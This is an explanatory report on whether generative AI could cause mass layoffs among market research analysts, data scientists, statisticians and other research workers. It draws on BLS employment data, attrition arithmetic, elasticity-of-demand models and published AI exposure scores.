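# Will generative AI cause mass layoffs in research and data jobs within ten years? The evidence

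## Research and data jobs, and what would count as mass layoffs

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and analysis on request. Much of the work in research and data jobs is of this kind, including reading, cleaning data, writing code and drafting reports. Economists, employers and workers in these jobs disagree about whether employers will dismiss data scientists, analysts, market researchers, statisticians and scientists in large numbers by some point between 2031 and 2036.

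Part of the disagreement is about what "mass layoffs" means. An occupation can lose a third of its jobs without any layoffs if employers stop replacing the people who leave. A company can also lay off several hundred analysts in a month while the occupation as a whole is growing.

### Who does this work

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts jobs and projects their number ten years ahead, estimates that the country had about 170 million jobs in 2024. The research and data occupations in the table below add up to roughly 2.5 million of them, or 1.5 percent.

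Market research analysts make up more than a third of that total. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Market Research Analysts*, they write questionnaires, gather figures on customers and competitors, analyse them with statistical software, and present the results to clients and managers in charts and reports. The official category also includes marketing specialists, and the careers site MyFuture lists search-engine marketing and web metrics as part of the work. The count of 941,700 does not separate people who do this marketing work from those who mainly do research.

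Data scientists work out which data could answer a question, clean the data so that software can read them, build and test statistical models, and recommend what the business should do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists* counts 245,900 of them in 2024 and lists computer services, insurers and company head offices as the largest employers. Survey researchers plan polls and studies, test whether people understand the questions, coordinate the interviewers, and correct for people who didn't respond, according to the bureau's *Survey Researchers*.

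Statisticians design samples and experiments and test whether a difference in the figures could be due to chance. Operations research analysts build mathematical models of schedules, stocks and routes to find better ways of running them. Financial analysts value companies and investments. Economists study prices, jobs and policy, mostly using data that someone else collected. Scientists do experiments or fieldwork, which need hands and instruments, but they also do a lot of reading, analysis and writing. Research assistants find sources, code survey answers and check tables for all of them, and data entry clerks type in and correct the records.

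The table gives the size of each occupation and its separation rate, the share of its workers who leave it in a year for any reason. The rates are the bureau's projected yearly averages for 2024 to 2034, and the parts do not always add up to the total because of rounding.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2024 | Leave the labour force, % a year | Move to another occupation, % a year | Separation rate, % a year |
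|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 941,700 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Life scientists | 404,800 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 368,500 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Physical scientists | 284,900 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Data scientists | 245,900 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Operations research analysts | 112,100 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Social science research assistants | 40,600 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
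| Computer and information research scientists | 40,300 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Statisticians | 32,200 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Economists | 17,600 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Survey researchers | 8,800 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Mathematicians | 2,400 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The table leaves out laboratory technicians and the clerks, whom the bureau counts as office workers. It also leaves out most academics, because the bureau classes a professor who both teaches and does research as a teacher. Its count of 17,600 economists therefore excludes the 15,800 people who teach economics in colleges and universities.

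"Data analyst" is a very common job title, but it has no official category. Government statisticians classify workers by what they do, regardless of title. They count a data analyst who builds predictive models as a data scientist, one who studies customers as a market research analyst, one who studies investments as a financial analyst, and one who plans deliveries as an operations research analyst. They also count business intelligence analysts, who build charts and dashboards for managers, as data scientists.

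Even the official job categories overlap. O*NET OnLine's *Data Scientists*, the entry for that occupation in the government's database of job tasks, includes designing surveys and opinion polls and choosing whom to sample, which survey researchers also do daily. When employers reassign duties, people can move from one category to another while staying with the same employer. A fall in one row of the table therefore needs to be checked against the neighboring rows before anyone blames AI.

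### Dismissed, not replaced, or doing different work

A layoff is a dismissal for business reasons, not because of anything the worker did. Attrition happens when a workforce shrinks because the employer does not replace people who leave. Displacement, the broader term, is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because machines do its work, whether through layoffs or attrition.

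Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does the task. Suppose a market research team must sort 2,000 written answers to an open survey question into themes. If an AI system sorts them and the results go straight into the tables, that is automation. If an analyst asks the system for a first list of themes, corrects it and decides the doubtful cases, that is augmentation. The same tool can be used both ways. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives automated use more weight than augmentative use in its measure of displacement risk. That seems reasonable, but the measure still describes tasks rather than job losses.

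Sorting answers is a small part of an analyst's job, and automating it leaves the employer with several options. If the workload of a team of ten analysts falls by a fifth, the employer can dismiss two of them, wait until two leave voluntarily and not replace them, or keep all ten and have them run more surveys or spend more time on interviews and with the client.

In the first case, two people lose their income and may claim unemployment benefit. In the second, nobody loses their income, but two applicants, quite possibly new graduates, miss out on jobs they would have got. The team ends up with eight people either way, so headcount alone is not enough to distinguish dismissals from attrition. That requires records of who left, why, and whom the employer hired afterwards. In the third case, headcount stays the same and only people's daily work changes, which few official statistics track.

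Signs of all these outcomes had appeared by mid-2026. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), says AI may have caused some narrow layoffs. It also cites personnel executives who saw AI's effects more in merged roles and forgone hiring than in layoffs, and describes a large Danish study in which AI had rearranged workers' tasks and time but had not yet changed their employment, hours or earnings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) likewise says new technology may change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing overall demand for it.

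### What the law calls a mass layoff

The U.S. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (WARN Act) requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' written notice before a mass layoff. It defines a mass layoff as one in which at least 50 employees, making up at least 33 percent of the staff at a single site, lose their jobs within 30 days. If at least 500 employees lose their jobs, the percentage requirement does not apply. Part-time workers do not count towards these numbers. Smaller rounds of layoffs at the same site within 90 days are counted together, unless the employer can show that they had separate causes.

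The act distinguishes layoffs from attrition, as the definitions above do. Its term "employment loss" excludes discharge for cause, voluntary departure and retirement, so an employer that shrinks only by not replacing people who leave does not have to give notice, however much it shrinks.

The thresholds give odd results when applied to an occupation. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains that employers do not have to add up losses across their sites. A company with 20 offices of 400 people each could dismiss all 40 analysts in every office, 800 people in a month, and owe no notice under the federal act. But a warehouse company that lays off 50 of the 150 packers at its only site has carried out a mass layoff. Market research analysts are closer to the first case because they work in small numbers almost everywhere. Consulting,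 the industry that employs the most, has only a tenth of the total. The act also does not apply to federal, state or local government, so it leaves out statistical agencies and public laboratories.

A second official definition came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mass Layoff Statistics* programme, which recorded a mass layoff when at least 50 people filed new claims for unemployment insurance against one establishment within five weeks. If the employer then confirmed that 50 or more workers had been off the job for at least 31 days, the bureau called it an extended mass layoff. *The Mass Layoff Statistics*, a chapter of the bureau's methods handbook, explains that the programme classified establishments by industry and location. The figures could therefore show that an insurer in Ohio had cut 300 jobs, but they were not designed to show how many of those workers were analysts. The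 programme ended in 2013 under sequestration, a round of automatic federal budget cuts, well before generative AI reached offices.

### A threshold for an occupation

Neither definition fits an occupation, so this report uses its own working threshold. It counts mass layoffs as having happened when an occupation loses at least a quarter of its jobs within ten years and dismissals account for more than half of the loss. For market research analysts, that would be about 235,000 jobs, at least 118,000 of them ended by dismissal. For data scientists, it would be about 61,000 jobs.

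The choice of a quarter is a judgement, and a fifth or a third would also be easy to defend. A quarter is well beyond what official forecasters expect. Of the occupations in the table, the bureau projected the steepest fall for survey researchers, at about 5 percent over ten years. The condition about dismissals matters at least as much as the size of the loss, because attrition alone can shrink an occupation by a quarter.

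### How far attrition alone can go

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 87,200 openings a year for market research analysts from 2024 to 2034. It expected the occupation to add 63,000 jobs over the decade, or about 6,300 a year. The other 80,900 openings each year would come from workers leaving.

Against the 941,700 jobs of 2024, 80,900 leavers are 8.6 percent. (The bureau's own rate is the 8.3 percent in the table, because it divides by the occupation's average size over a decade of growth.) If every employer stopped hiring market research analysts and the same share kept leaving, 91.4 percent of the workforce would remain after one year, and 91.4 percent of those after two. After *t* years the remaining share is 0.914 to the power *t*:

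- after five years, 0.914⁵ = 0.64, a loss of 36 percent, with about 601,000 jobs left
- after ten years, 0.914¹⁰ = 0.41, a loss of 59 percent, with about 383,000 jobs left

Employment could fall by a quarter without any employer laying anyone off. This would not require a complete hiring freeze, which is unrealistic across a whole country. A workforce that shrinks by 2.8 percent a year falls to about 75 percent of its original size after ten years (0.972¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). With 8.6 percent of workers leaving each year, employers would reach that rate by replacing two in three leavers. They would still hire about 54,000 market research analysts in the first year. Job advertisements would continue to appear, and existing staff would notice little change.

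How easily employers can cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled depends on how fast people leave. Social science research assistants leave at a rate of 12.2 percent a year, so employers could replace more than three in four of them and still cut a quarter of the jobs in ten years. To make the same cut among data scientists, who leave at 5.3 percent a year, employers would have to keep more than half of the vacancies unfilled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a mild version of this process for survey researchers. It expects their number to fall by 500 between 2025 and 2035, from a newer count of 9,800, but still expects about 600 openings a year, all to replace people who left.

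The arithmetic assumes that people keep leaving at the usual rate. Some of those who usually leave were laid off and then found other work, so the number who leave by choice must be somewhat lower than 80,900. The rate also excludes people who change employers but stay in the same occupation, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes in its account of the method. A single firm loses those people too, so it can shrink by attrition faster than the occupation does.

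A more serious weakness is that people leave less often when other employers have also stopped hiring. Two in three market research analysts who leave go to a different occupation, which they can do only if employers there are hiring. The bureau's projections assume full employment in the final year. If AI held down hiring across office work, many analysts who would otherwise have moved would stay.

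In the extreme case, nobody changes occupation, and workers leave only by retiring or otherwise exiting the labour force. Market research analysts exit at 2.8 percent a year, so employers could cut their number by a quarter in ten years without layoffs, but only by hiring no one. Data scientists exit at 2.0 percent a year, so a ten-year hiring freeze would cut their number by only 18 percent. Employers who wanted a quarter fewer data scientists would have to dismiss some of them.

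## Why automating tasks can shrink or enlarge an occupation

AI will not necessarily make employers want a smaller workforce, whether through attrition or dismissals. If AI halves the time it takes to analyse a survey, a research company may need half as many analysts. But if lower prices lead clients to order three times as many surveys, the company may need more analysts than before. Economists know fairly precisely what determines which outcome occurs, although they lack one of the main figures needed to predict it for research and data jobs.

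### A job as a bundle of tasks

Many economists start from the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In it, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. A data analyst's tasks might include finding out what a client wants to know, cleaning the data, writing code, drawing charts and explaining the result.

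If AI becomes cheaper than an analyst at cleaning data, each report will take fewer hours of human work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss of tasks to AI the displacement effect, but employment in the occupation may or may not fall. Reports also cost less to produce, so clients may buy more of them, which adds to the tasks that people still do. In the reinstatement effect, which takes longer, firms create new tasks for people, such as auditing the data that AI has cleaned.

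Workers fare worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it removes their work but hardly lowers the price of the product, so few new orders follow. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so", and Deming, Ong and Summers repeat their example of automated checkouts in shops in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025). An AI system that codes survey answers but costs nearly as much in fees and checking as the assistant it replaces would be another example. New tasks do not always make up for the work lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement of workers through new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

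### From hours saved to jobs

A short formula describes the first two effects. If AI saves a share *s* of the labour in each report, a report takes (1 − *s*) times as many hours as before. If labour is the only cost and the employer passes on the whole saving, the price also falls to (1 − *s*) times its old level.

How many more reports clients then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If ε is constant, the number of reports grows by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−ε). Employment is hours per report times the number of reports, so it changes by a factor of

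(1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*)^(−ε) = (1 − *s*)^(1 − ε)

For an analytics team in which AI saves 40 percent of the labour (*s* = 0.4), the results are:

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Price of a report | Reports sold | Employment | A team of ten becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −40% | +29% | −23% | 7.7 |
| 1 | −40% | +67% | no change | 10 |
| 1.5 | −40% | +115% | +29% | 12.9 |

Employment falls when ε is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. Larger labour savings from AI make the change bigger but don't alter its direction. At ε = 0.5, a labour saving of 44 percent would eliminate a quarter of the occupation's jobs, the size of loss used in the working threshold for mass layoffs.

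Whether employers would dismiss anyone depends on how fast employment falls. A 23 percent fall spread over ten years is about 2.5 percent a year, which is less than the share of workers who normally leave each research and data occupation annually. If the same fall came within a year, it would far exceed the 8.6 percent of market research analysts who leave in that time.

### What the formula leaves out

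Labour is rarely the only cost. A market research company also pays for respondents, software and offices. If wages make up 60 percent of its costs, a 40 percent saving in labour lowers the price by only 24 percent. At ε = 1.5, the team of ten shrinks to about nine instead of growing to thirteen, as it did under the simple formula. The team would stay at ten if ε were about 1.9.

The employer may also keep some of the saving. If labour is the only cost and half the saving goes to profit, the price falls by 20 percent, and at ε = 1.5 employment drops by 16 percent. Employment growth therefore requires competition between research companies as well as clients who buy much more when prices fall.

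Many data analysts work for managers in their own company, so the elasticity measures how those managers respond when reports get cheaper. If a manager spends a fixed budget on analysis whatever each report costs, the elasticity is exactly 1 and the team stays the same size. The elasticity is 0 if the manager wants a fixed list of monthly reports, and the team then shrinks by the full 40 percent.

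Two other omissions make the formula too pessimistic about employment. It holds pay constant, although lower pay would save some jobs if demand for analysts fell. It also includes only AI's effect on price, but Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a better service can attract people who previously went without it.

### How much more analysis would clients buy?

No published estimate of ε appears to exist for data analysis, market research or science. The nearest evidence comes from manufacturing, and it gives reason to doubt that ε stays constant. Bessen (2018) studied American textiles, steel and cars over more than a century. Early on, elasticities were between 2.13 and 6.77, and employment grew as machines made the products cheaper. By the end, elasticities were between 0.02 and 0.16, and further automation cut jobs.

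In VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, Bessen explains the decline by what people use a product for. When the price is high, they buy it only for the most valuable uses. As the price falls, they buy it for many more uses, until few are left to add. For example, a family with one set of clothes each will buy more when cloth gets cheaper, but hardly any more once their wardrobes are full.

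It is hard to tell how far analysis has moved along this path. Many small shops have never commissioned a customer survey but might do so at a tenth of the price. Deming and colleagues suggest that demand for good ideas and careful analysis "may be nearly unlimited". But managers have limited time to read analysis and act on it, and a statistical agency needs only one official inflation rate a month, however little it costs to calculate. The elasticity of demand is probably high for exploratory work that businesses have gone without, and low for routine reporting.

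### The tasks that remain

The formula also treats every hour of an analyst's work as interchangeable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider work in which one bad step spoils the rest. A good statistical model is useless if the analyst misunderstood the client's question, so Gans and Goldfarb multiply the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them.

Suppose an analyst spends 40 hours on a study, eight on each of five tasks: agreeing the question, cleaning the data, modelling, drawing charts and explaining the results. Each task has a quality of 1, and the output is the product of the five qualities, so it is also 1. If AI does the cleaning, modelling and charts equally well, the analyst has 20 hours for each of the other two tasks. If quality rises in proportion to hours, those two reach 2.5 each, and the output rises to 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The output would rise even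 if AI did its three tasks worse than the analyst did, as long as the quality of each stayed above about 0.54, since 0.543³ × 6.25 ≈ 1.

The size of that gain depends on the generous assumption that 20 hours of explaining is two and a half times as good as eight. It is more believable that there is some gain, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude from this that workers' income can rise when AI does part of their job, and that scores that add up the exposed tasks will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another.

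Whether automation shrinks an occupation depends partly on whether customers buy the extra output. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm fires nine of the workers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent. For a whole team of analysts to stay as busy as before, clients would then have to want ten times as much analysis, or much better analysis.

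#### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The effect on an occupation also depends on which tasks AI takes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, describe how spreadsheets and accounting software took over much of the easier work of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, such as recording transactions and compiling tables. The remaining work involved more problem-solving, and fewer people could do it. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of these clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18.

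Computers took over the harder part of stock and inventory clerks' work, leaving the clerks to count, weigh and stock. The number of clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and used the rarity of the words in them to judge how much expertise each task took.

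Easier calculation also coincided with growth in higher-level office jobs. Deming and colleagues report that financial, billing and information clerks fell from 2 percent of US jobs in 1990 to 1.1 percent in 2024. Business and financial operations, the official group that includes accountants, financial analysts and market research analysts, gained 3.5 million jobs between 2013 and 2023. Spreadsheets can't explain all of this, and the people who lost clerical work did not necessarily get the new jobs. About two-thirds of workers in management and business occupations have a four-year degree, compared with less than a third in sales and office support.

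AI could shrink or enlarge the data analyst occupation, depending on which tasks it takes over. If AI cleans the data and draws the charts, while people design studies and decide the doubtful cases, the occupation will resemble bookkeeping, with fewer, better-paid jobs and little work for beginners. If AI does the statistics and the code, while people collect requests and present the results, workers without a statistics degree could do the job for less pay, and employment might rise. Autor and Thompson also found that occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink.

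Their model assumes that the elasticity of demand is above 1, though they acknowledge that clerks may instead have lost jobs because customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. It also assumes that the remaining tasks stay in the occupation, but Gans notes that firms can redraw jobs after automation. A company whose analysts now only agree on questions and explain results, for instance, could give both tasks to its product managers and dismiss the analysts.

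#### Savings in one place or spread across the job

Suppose AI saves two analysts 40 percent of their working week. The first saves all of it on data cleaning and charts, which AI now does completely, and can spend the two free days on modelling and clients. The second saves 40 percent on every task, so her employer gains less by shifting her time from one task to another.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on US data from 2010 to 2023. Firms' demand for an occupation fell when its tasks were more exposed to AI on average, but it fell less when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. To isolate the effect of AI, the study used firms' historical recruiting links with universities to predict which firms would adopt it. The overall effect on employment was modest, because firms that adopted AI grew and needed more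 workers. Demand for analysts could still shrink if that growth is in other occupations, such as sales or engineering, and most of the period came before generative AI.

The order of the tasks also seems to matter. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that AI tends to do consecutive steps, and does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. An analyst who has to call a supplier or consult a colleague between steps has less to gain from AI than one who cleans, models and charts data without interruption and can hand over the whole sequence.

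### When AI can do the whole job

Everything hopeful so far depends on people still having something to do in each report. At ε = 1.5, the simple formula has employment tripling when AI saves 90 percent of the labour and growing tenfold when it saves 99 percent. At 100 percent there is nobody left to employ. The formula goes wrong partly because it lets the price fall almost to zero, when running AI costs money. Suppose that cost adds 5 percent of the old price to every report. Employment then changes by a factor of (1 − *s*) × (1 − *s* + 0.05)^(−1.5):

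| Labour saved by AI | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| 40% | +14% |
| 90% | +72% |
| 95% | +58% |
| 99% | −32% |
| 100% | −100% |

In the last row, clients buy 89 times as many reports as they did at the start, and AI produces all of them. Strong demand for analysis keeps analysts employed only while each extra report needs some human work. Years of growing employment would therefore be weak evidence that the jobs were safe.

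Employers' incentives could make an occupation's switch from growing to shrinking more abrupt. Imas argues that a firm gains little from an expensive system that automates one task out of twenty, because it still has to pay someone for the other nineteen. If the same system automates the last task, the firm saves the whole salary. He thinks jobs with few distinct tasks are most at risk, which would put data entry clerks at much greater risk than analysts. A reader of his essay concluded, more harshly, that office workers in general will become more valuable until AI can do nearly everything, and then lose their jobs all at once.

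Pay might be a poor early sign of job losses, because the last few analysts could still be well paid. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a model in which the number of jobs that people fill shrinks as automation nears completion, but average income in the remaining jobs need not collapse.

Telephone operators are the clearest historical case of automation shrinking an occupation. Connecting calls was nearly the whole job, and automatic switches could do it. Americans went on to make far more telephone calls, but the extra calls went through the switches and created hardly any work for operators. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the switches with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists, which removes only a small part of their work.

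People could still find work in new tasks. "Data scientist", for example, is a recent job title. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by the economist David Autor and colleagues that about six in ten US workers in 2018, and 74 percent of professionals, had job titles that had appeared since 1940.

New work may arrive late, however. In the same data, job titles added in the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of labour in 1990, and those added in the 1990s for 11.4 percent in 2000, more than two decades after the first mass-market personal computers. An earlier study by Jeffrey Lin, which used different lists of titles, found a fall from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000, so the timing is uncertain. More fundamentally, new tasks create jobs only if people do them better or more cheaply than AI. Checking AI's analysis is a new task today, but AI may learn to do that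 too.

### How fast occupations have changed

An occupation that lost a quarter of its jobs in ten years would be shrinking fast by historical standards. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell by 31 percent over 38 years, or about 1 percent a year. Deming and colleagues calculate that farming's share of US employment fell by 20 to 25 percent per decade between 1880 and 1980, and that blue-collar production's share fell by about 20 percent per decade after 1970. Office and administrative support lost 22 percent of its share between 2012 and 2022.

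These are shares of a growing total, so the number of jobs usually fell by a smaller percentage. Retail sales workers went from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of employment between 2013 and 2023, a drop of about a quarter, but the number of retail sales jobs fell by 850,000, or less than a tenth.

Deming and colleagues measure "churn" by adding up the size of the change in each occupation group's share of employment, whether a gain or a loss. Between 2012 and 2022, sales fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of jobs and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which added 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to churn. Since 1880, churn has been highest from 1940 to 1970 and lowest from 1990 to 2017. Between 2010 and 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s, though the pandemic accounts for an unknown part of that. The measure uses only about 20 broad groups, so it would miss a collapse in data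 analysis if growth in other jobs in the same group offset it.

In January 2025, Deming and colleagues expected AI's effects to take decades, as those of steam and electricity did. Only half of US factory capacity had electric power by the early 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's light bulb. The comparison may be misleading because factories had to rebuild around electric motors, whereas an analyst can start using a new AI model the day it comes out.

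Reorganising a company to automate work can take decades. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that AT&T needed nearly a century to automate its telephone switchboards. Operators' work was tied to so many other parts of the business that the company had to adapt those first, and even then automatic switching paid off only in larger markets. In an analytics team, automation can be delayed by old databases, privacy rules and managers who want a named person to answer for the figures. The length of the delay will largely determine whether employers can shrink their teams by not replacing people who leave or have to dismiss staff.

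## Which research and data jobs are most exposed to AI

How much labour AI can save, *s* in the formula above, varies by job. Economists approximate it with exposure scores, which estimate either how much of a job's work AI could speed up or how much of it people already do with AI. Market research analysts, data scientists and statisticians all rank near the top for work AI could speed up. In records of what people use AI for, market research analysts still rank near the top, but data scientists and statisticians score well below them.

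### From a list of tasks to a score

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, the US government's database of job tasks, which covers around 800 occupations. People or an AI model rate each task, and researchers average the ratings to get a score for the whole job.

Suppose a data analyst divides her week equally among ten tasks. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Raters decide that a language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, could halve the time she spends on five of them, such as writing code and drafting reports. Each of these gets a 1. Three others, such as pulling figures from the company's database, would need extra software built around the model, so each gets 0.5. The last two, such as persuading a reluctant department to share its data, get 0. Her job's theoretical exposure is

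(5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.65

Records of AI use then show people automating three of these tasks at work and using AI as a helper on three others. If automated tasks count fully and assisted ones count half, observed exposure is

(3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.45

A rating of 1 means only that AI could at least halve the time a task takes, so 0.65 doesn't mean that AI can do 65 percent of this job. If AI exactly halved the time on all eight exposed tasks, the analyst would save 40 percent of her hours, the same saving as in the earlier example of the analytics team. A task that AI cuts from an hour to half an hour also gets the same rating as one it takes over completely, although the difference matters a great deal for jobs.

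The weights are also a matter of judgement. The analyst's observed exposure would be 0.30 if assisted tasks had no weight and 0.60 if they had full weight. Anthropic tried many such variations on its own measure and found that the ranking of jobs hardly changed. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing jobs than for estimating how much of any one job AI could take over.

### Older measures of what AI could do

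Felten, Raj and Seamans built one of the earlier AI exposure scores, using AI data from 2020. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes their method. They asked online survey respondents whether each of ten AI applications was related to the abilities people need at work. They then combined the answers with O*NET's lists of the abilities each occupation requires, such as written comprehension, to score every occupation. An occupation can therefore score high even though no one was asked whether AI can do any of its tasks. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, still used the score in *AI and Jobs* (2025) to list the most and least exposed occupations.

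Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock switched from abilities to tasks in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). The ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0 in the example come from that paper. Experts on language models and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, both rated the tasks. The paper includes versions of the score that treat extra software differently. The analyst in the example scores 0.50 if only the tasks that a language model can speed up by itself count, and 0.80 if tasks that need extra software also count fully. Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang applied the same scheme with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the only rater.

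These scores are out of date as descriptions of AI. As Anthropic explains, Eloundou and colleagues' raters had to imagine a model that could process no more than 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. A transcript of one long customer interview would have been too long for it. Current models can process whole sets of transcripts and search the web, so some tasks rated 0 or 0.5 in 2023 would get a higher rating today. The old scores probably still rank jobs in roughly the right order, since office work already scored far higher than manual work, but they are likely to understate what AI can now do in most jobs.

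### Measures of what people use AI for

The newer scores are based on records of AI use. *Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, matched conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to O*NET's work activities, which are broader than tasks and often shared by several occupations. Its score reflects how often the AI succeeded and whether it handled at least a moderate part of the activity. Most of the data are from 2024.

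Massenkoff and McCrory published Anthropic's measure of observed exposure in March 2026. Anthropic counts a task as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it above 0 and people used Claude for it often enough at work. The usage data are from August and November 2025 and include conversations and requests that other software sends to Claude automatically. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. Anthropic then averages the results across each job's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

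A task counts as covered if enough people somewhere do it with Claude. If a small minority of market researchers had Claude sort survey answers into themes, that task could count as covered for the whole occupation. Observed exposure of 65 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI does 65 percent of the work.

Anthropic's measure could also understate exposure, because it doesn't count use on tasks that the 2023 raters scored 0, even if AI has since learned to do them. The effect is small so far, since tasks rated 0 account for only 3 percent of Claude use.

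Neither company can be sure who is using its AI. BLS points out that the data link conversations to tasks and do not show whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job. For example, a shop owner who asks Claude to compare competitors' prices may raise the score for market research analysts. Managers seem to use Claude this way often. In a survey of Claude users in the June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers mostly using Claude for other kinds of work.

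An analyst could be worse off if her manager uses Claude to draw a chart than if she uses it herself, because the manager may then never send her the request.

### The scores

The four measures in the table use different scales, so percentages in different rows can't be compared directly.

| Measure | AI or usage it reflects | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical exposure, from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings | Early 2023 | Computer and mathematical jobs, 94%; office and administrative jobs, 90% |
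| Eloundou and Felten scores combined, as a percentile of all jobs | 2020 to 2023 | Mathematicians, 100th; market research analysts, data scientists, statisticians and economists, 99th |
| Microsoft's score, from Copilot use | Mostly 2024 | Management analysts, 35%; college economics teachers, 35% |
| Anthropic's observed exposure, from Claude use | August and November 2025 | Data entry keyers, 67%; market research analysts, 65%; financial and investment analysts, 57%; data scientists, statisticians, survey researchers and laboratory scientists, 47% or less |

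The percentiles come from Singulariki's *AI exposure across work*, a personal website that merges the two older scores. It is a weaker source than the others, but its results are consistent with those for whole groups of jobs. The Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026) reports that data analysis is among the work activities most exposed to AI, and that about three-quarters of computer and mathematical employment is in the most exposed quarter.

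Microsoft's scores come from a Chicago Fed presentation. Management analysts, who advise organisations on how to run better, and college economics teachers have jobs closely related to research and data work. Both score 35 percent, as do web developers, while supervisors of firefighters score 1 percent.

The observed scores come from Anthropic's list of the ten most exposed occupations, which CBS News reproduced. Data entry keyers rank third, market research analysts fifth and financial analysts seventh. Euronews (2026) gives a more exact score for market research analysts, 64.8 percent. Computer user support specialists, in tenth place, score 47 percent. Data scientists, statisticians, survey researchers and laboratory scientists aren't on the list, so they score no higher than 47 percent.

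Data scientists score lower than market research analysts even though they write a lot of code, possibly because the market research category includes marketing specialists, and people use Claude a great deal for marketing. In the June data, 80 percent of the conversations that produced marketing content were for work. The market research score of 65 percent may therefore be more accurate for people who write advertising copy than for those who design customer surveys.

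Laboratory scientists spend part of their time on experiments, which language models can't carry out. Exposure scores average this work with reading, analysis and writing, so they understate how exposed the desk-based part of the job is.

### The gap between possible and actual use

Computer and mathematical jobs, which include data scientists, statisticians and operations research analysts, have a theoretical exposure of 94 percent and an observed exposure of 33 percent. People were using Claude for about a third of what raters in 2023 thought a language model could speed up.

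If the gap closed, so that workers used AI on every exposed task, and AI exactly halved the time each task took, they would save at least 47 percent of their hours. Under the simple formula, a 47 percent saving would cut employment by 27 percent at an elasticity of demand of 0.5, slightly more than the 25 percent in the working threshold for mass layoffs. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment would grow by 37 percent.

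Anthropic suggests that use lags behind because the models have limits, the law may restrict a task, the work may need special software, or a person may have to check the result. For example, the 2023 raters judged authorising drug refills to be fully exposed to AI, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it. Data teams face similar obstacles when their records contain medical or financial details that they are not allowed to send to an outside company.

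AI use lags further behind theoretical exposure in some fields than in others. Euronews calculates that observed exposure is 43 percent of theoretical exposure in sales, 30 percent in business and finance, and 5 percent in architecture and engineering, even though engineers' theoretical exposure is 85 percent. Market research and financial analysts are in the business and finance group but are far more exposed than the group as a whole.

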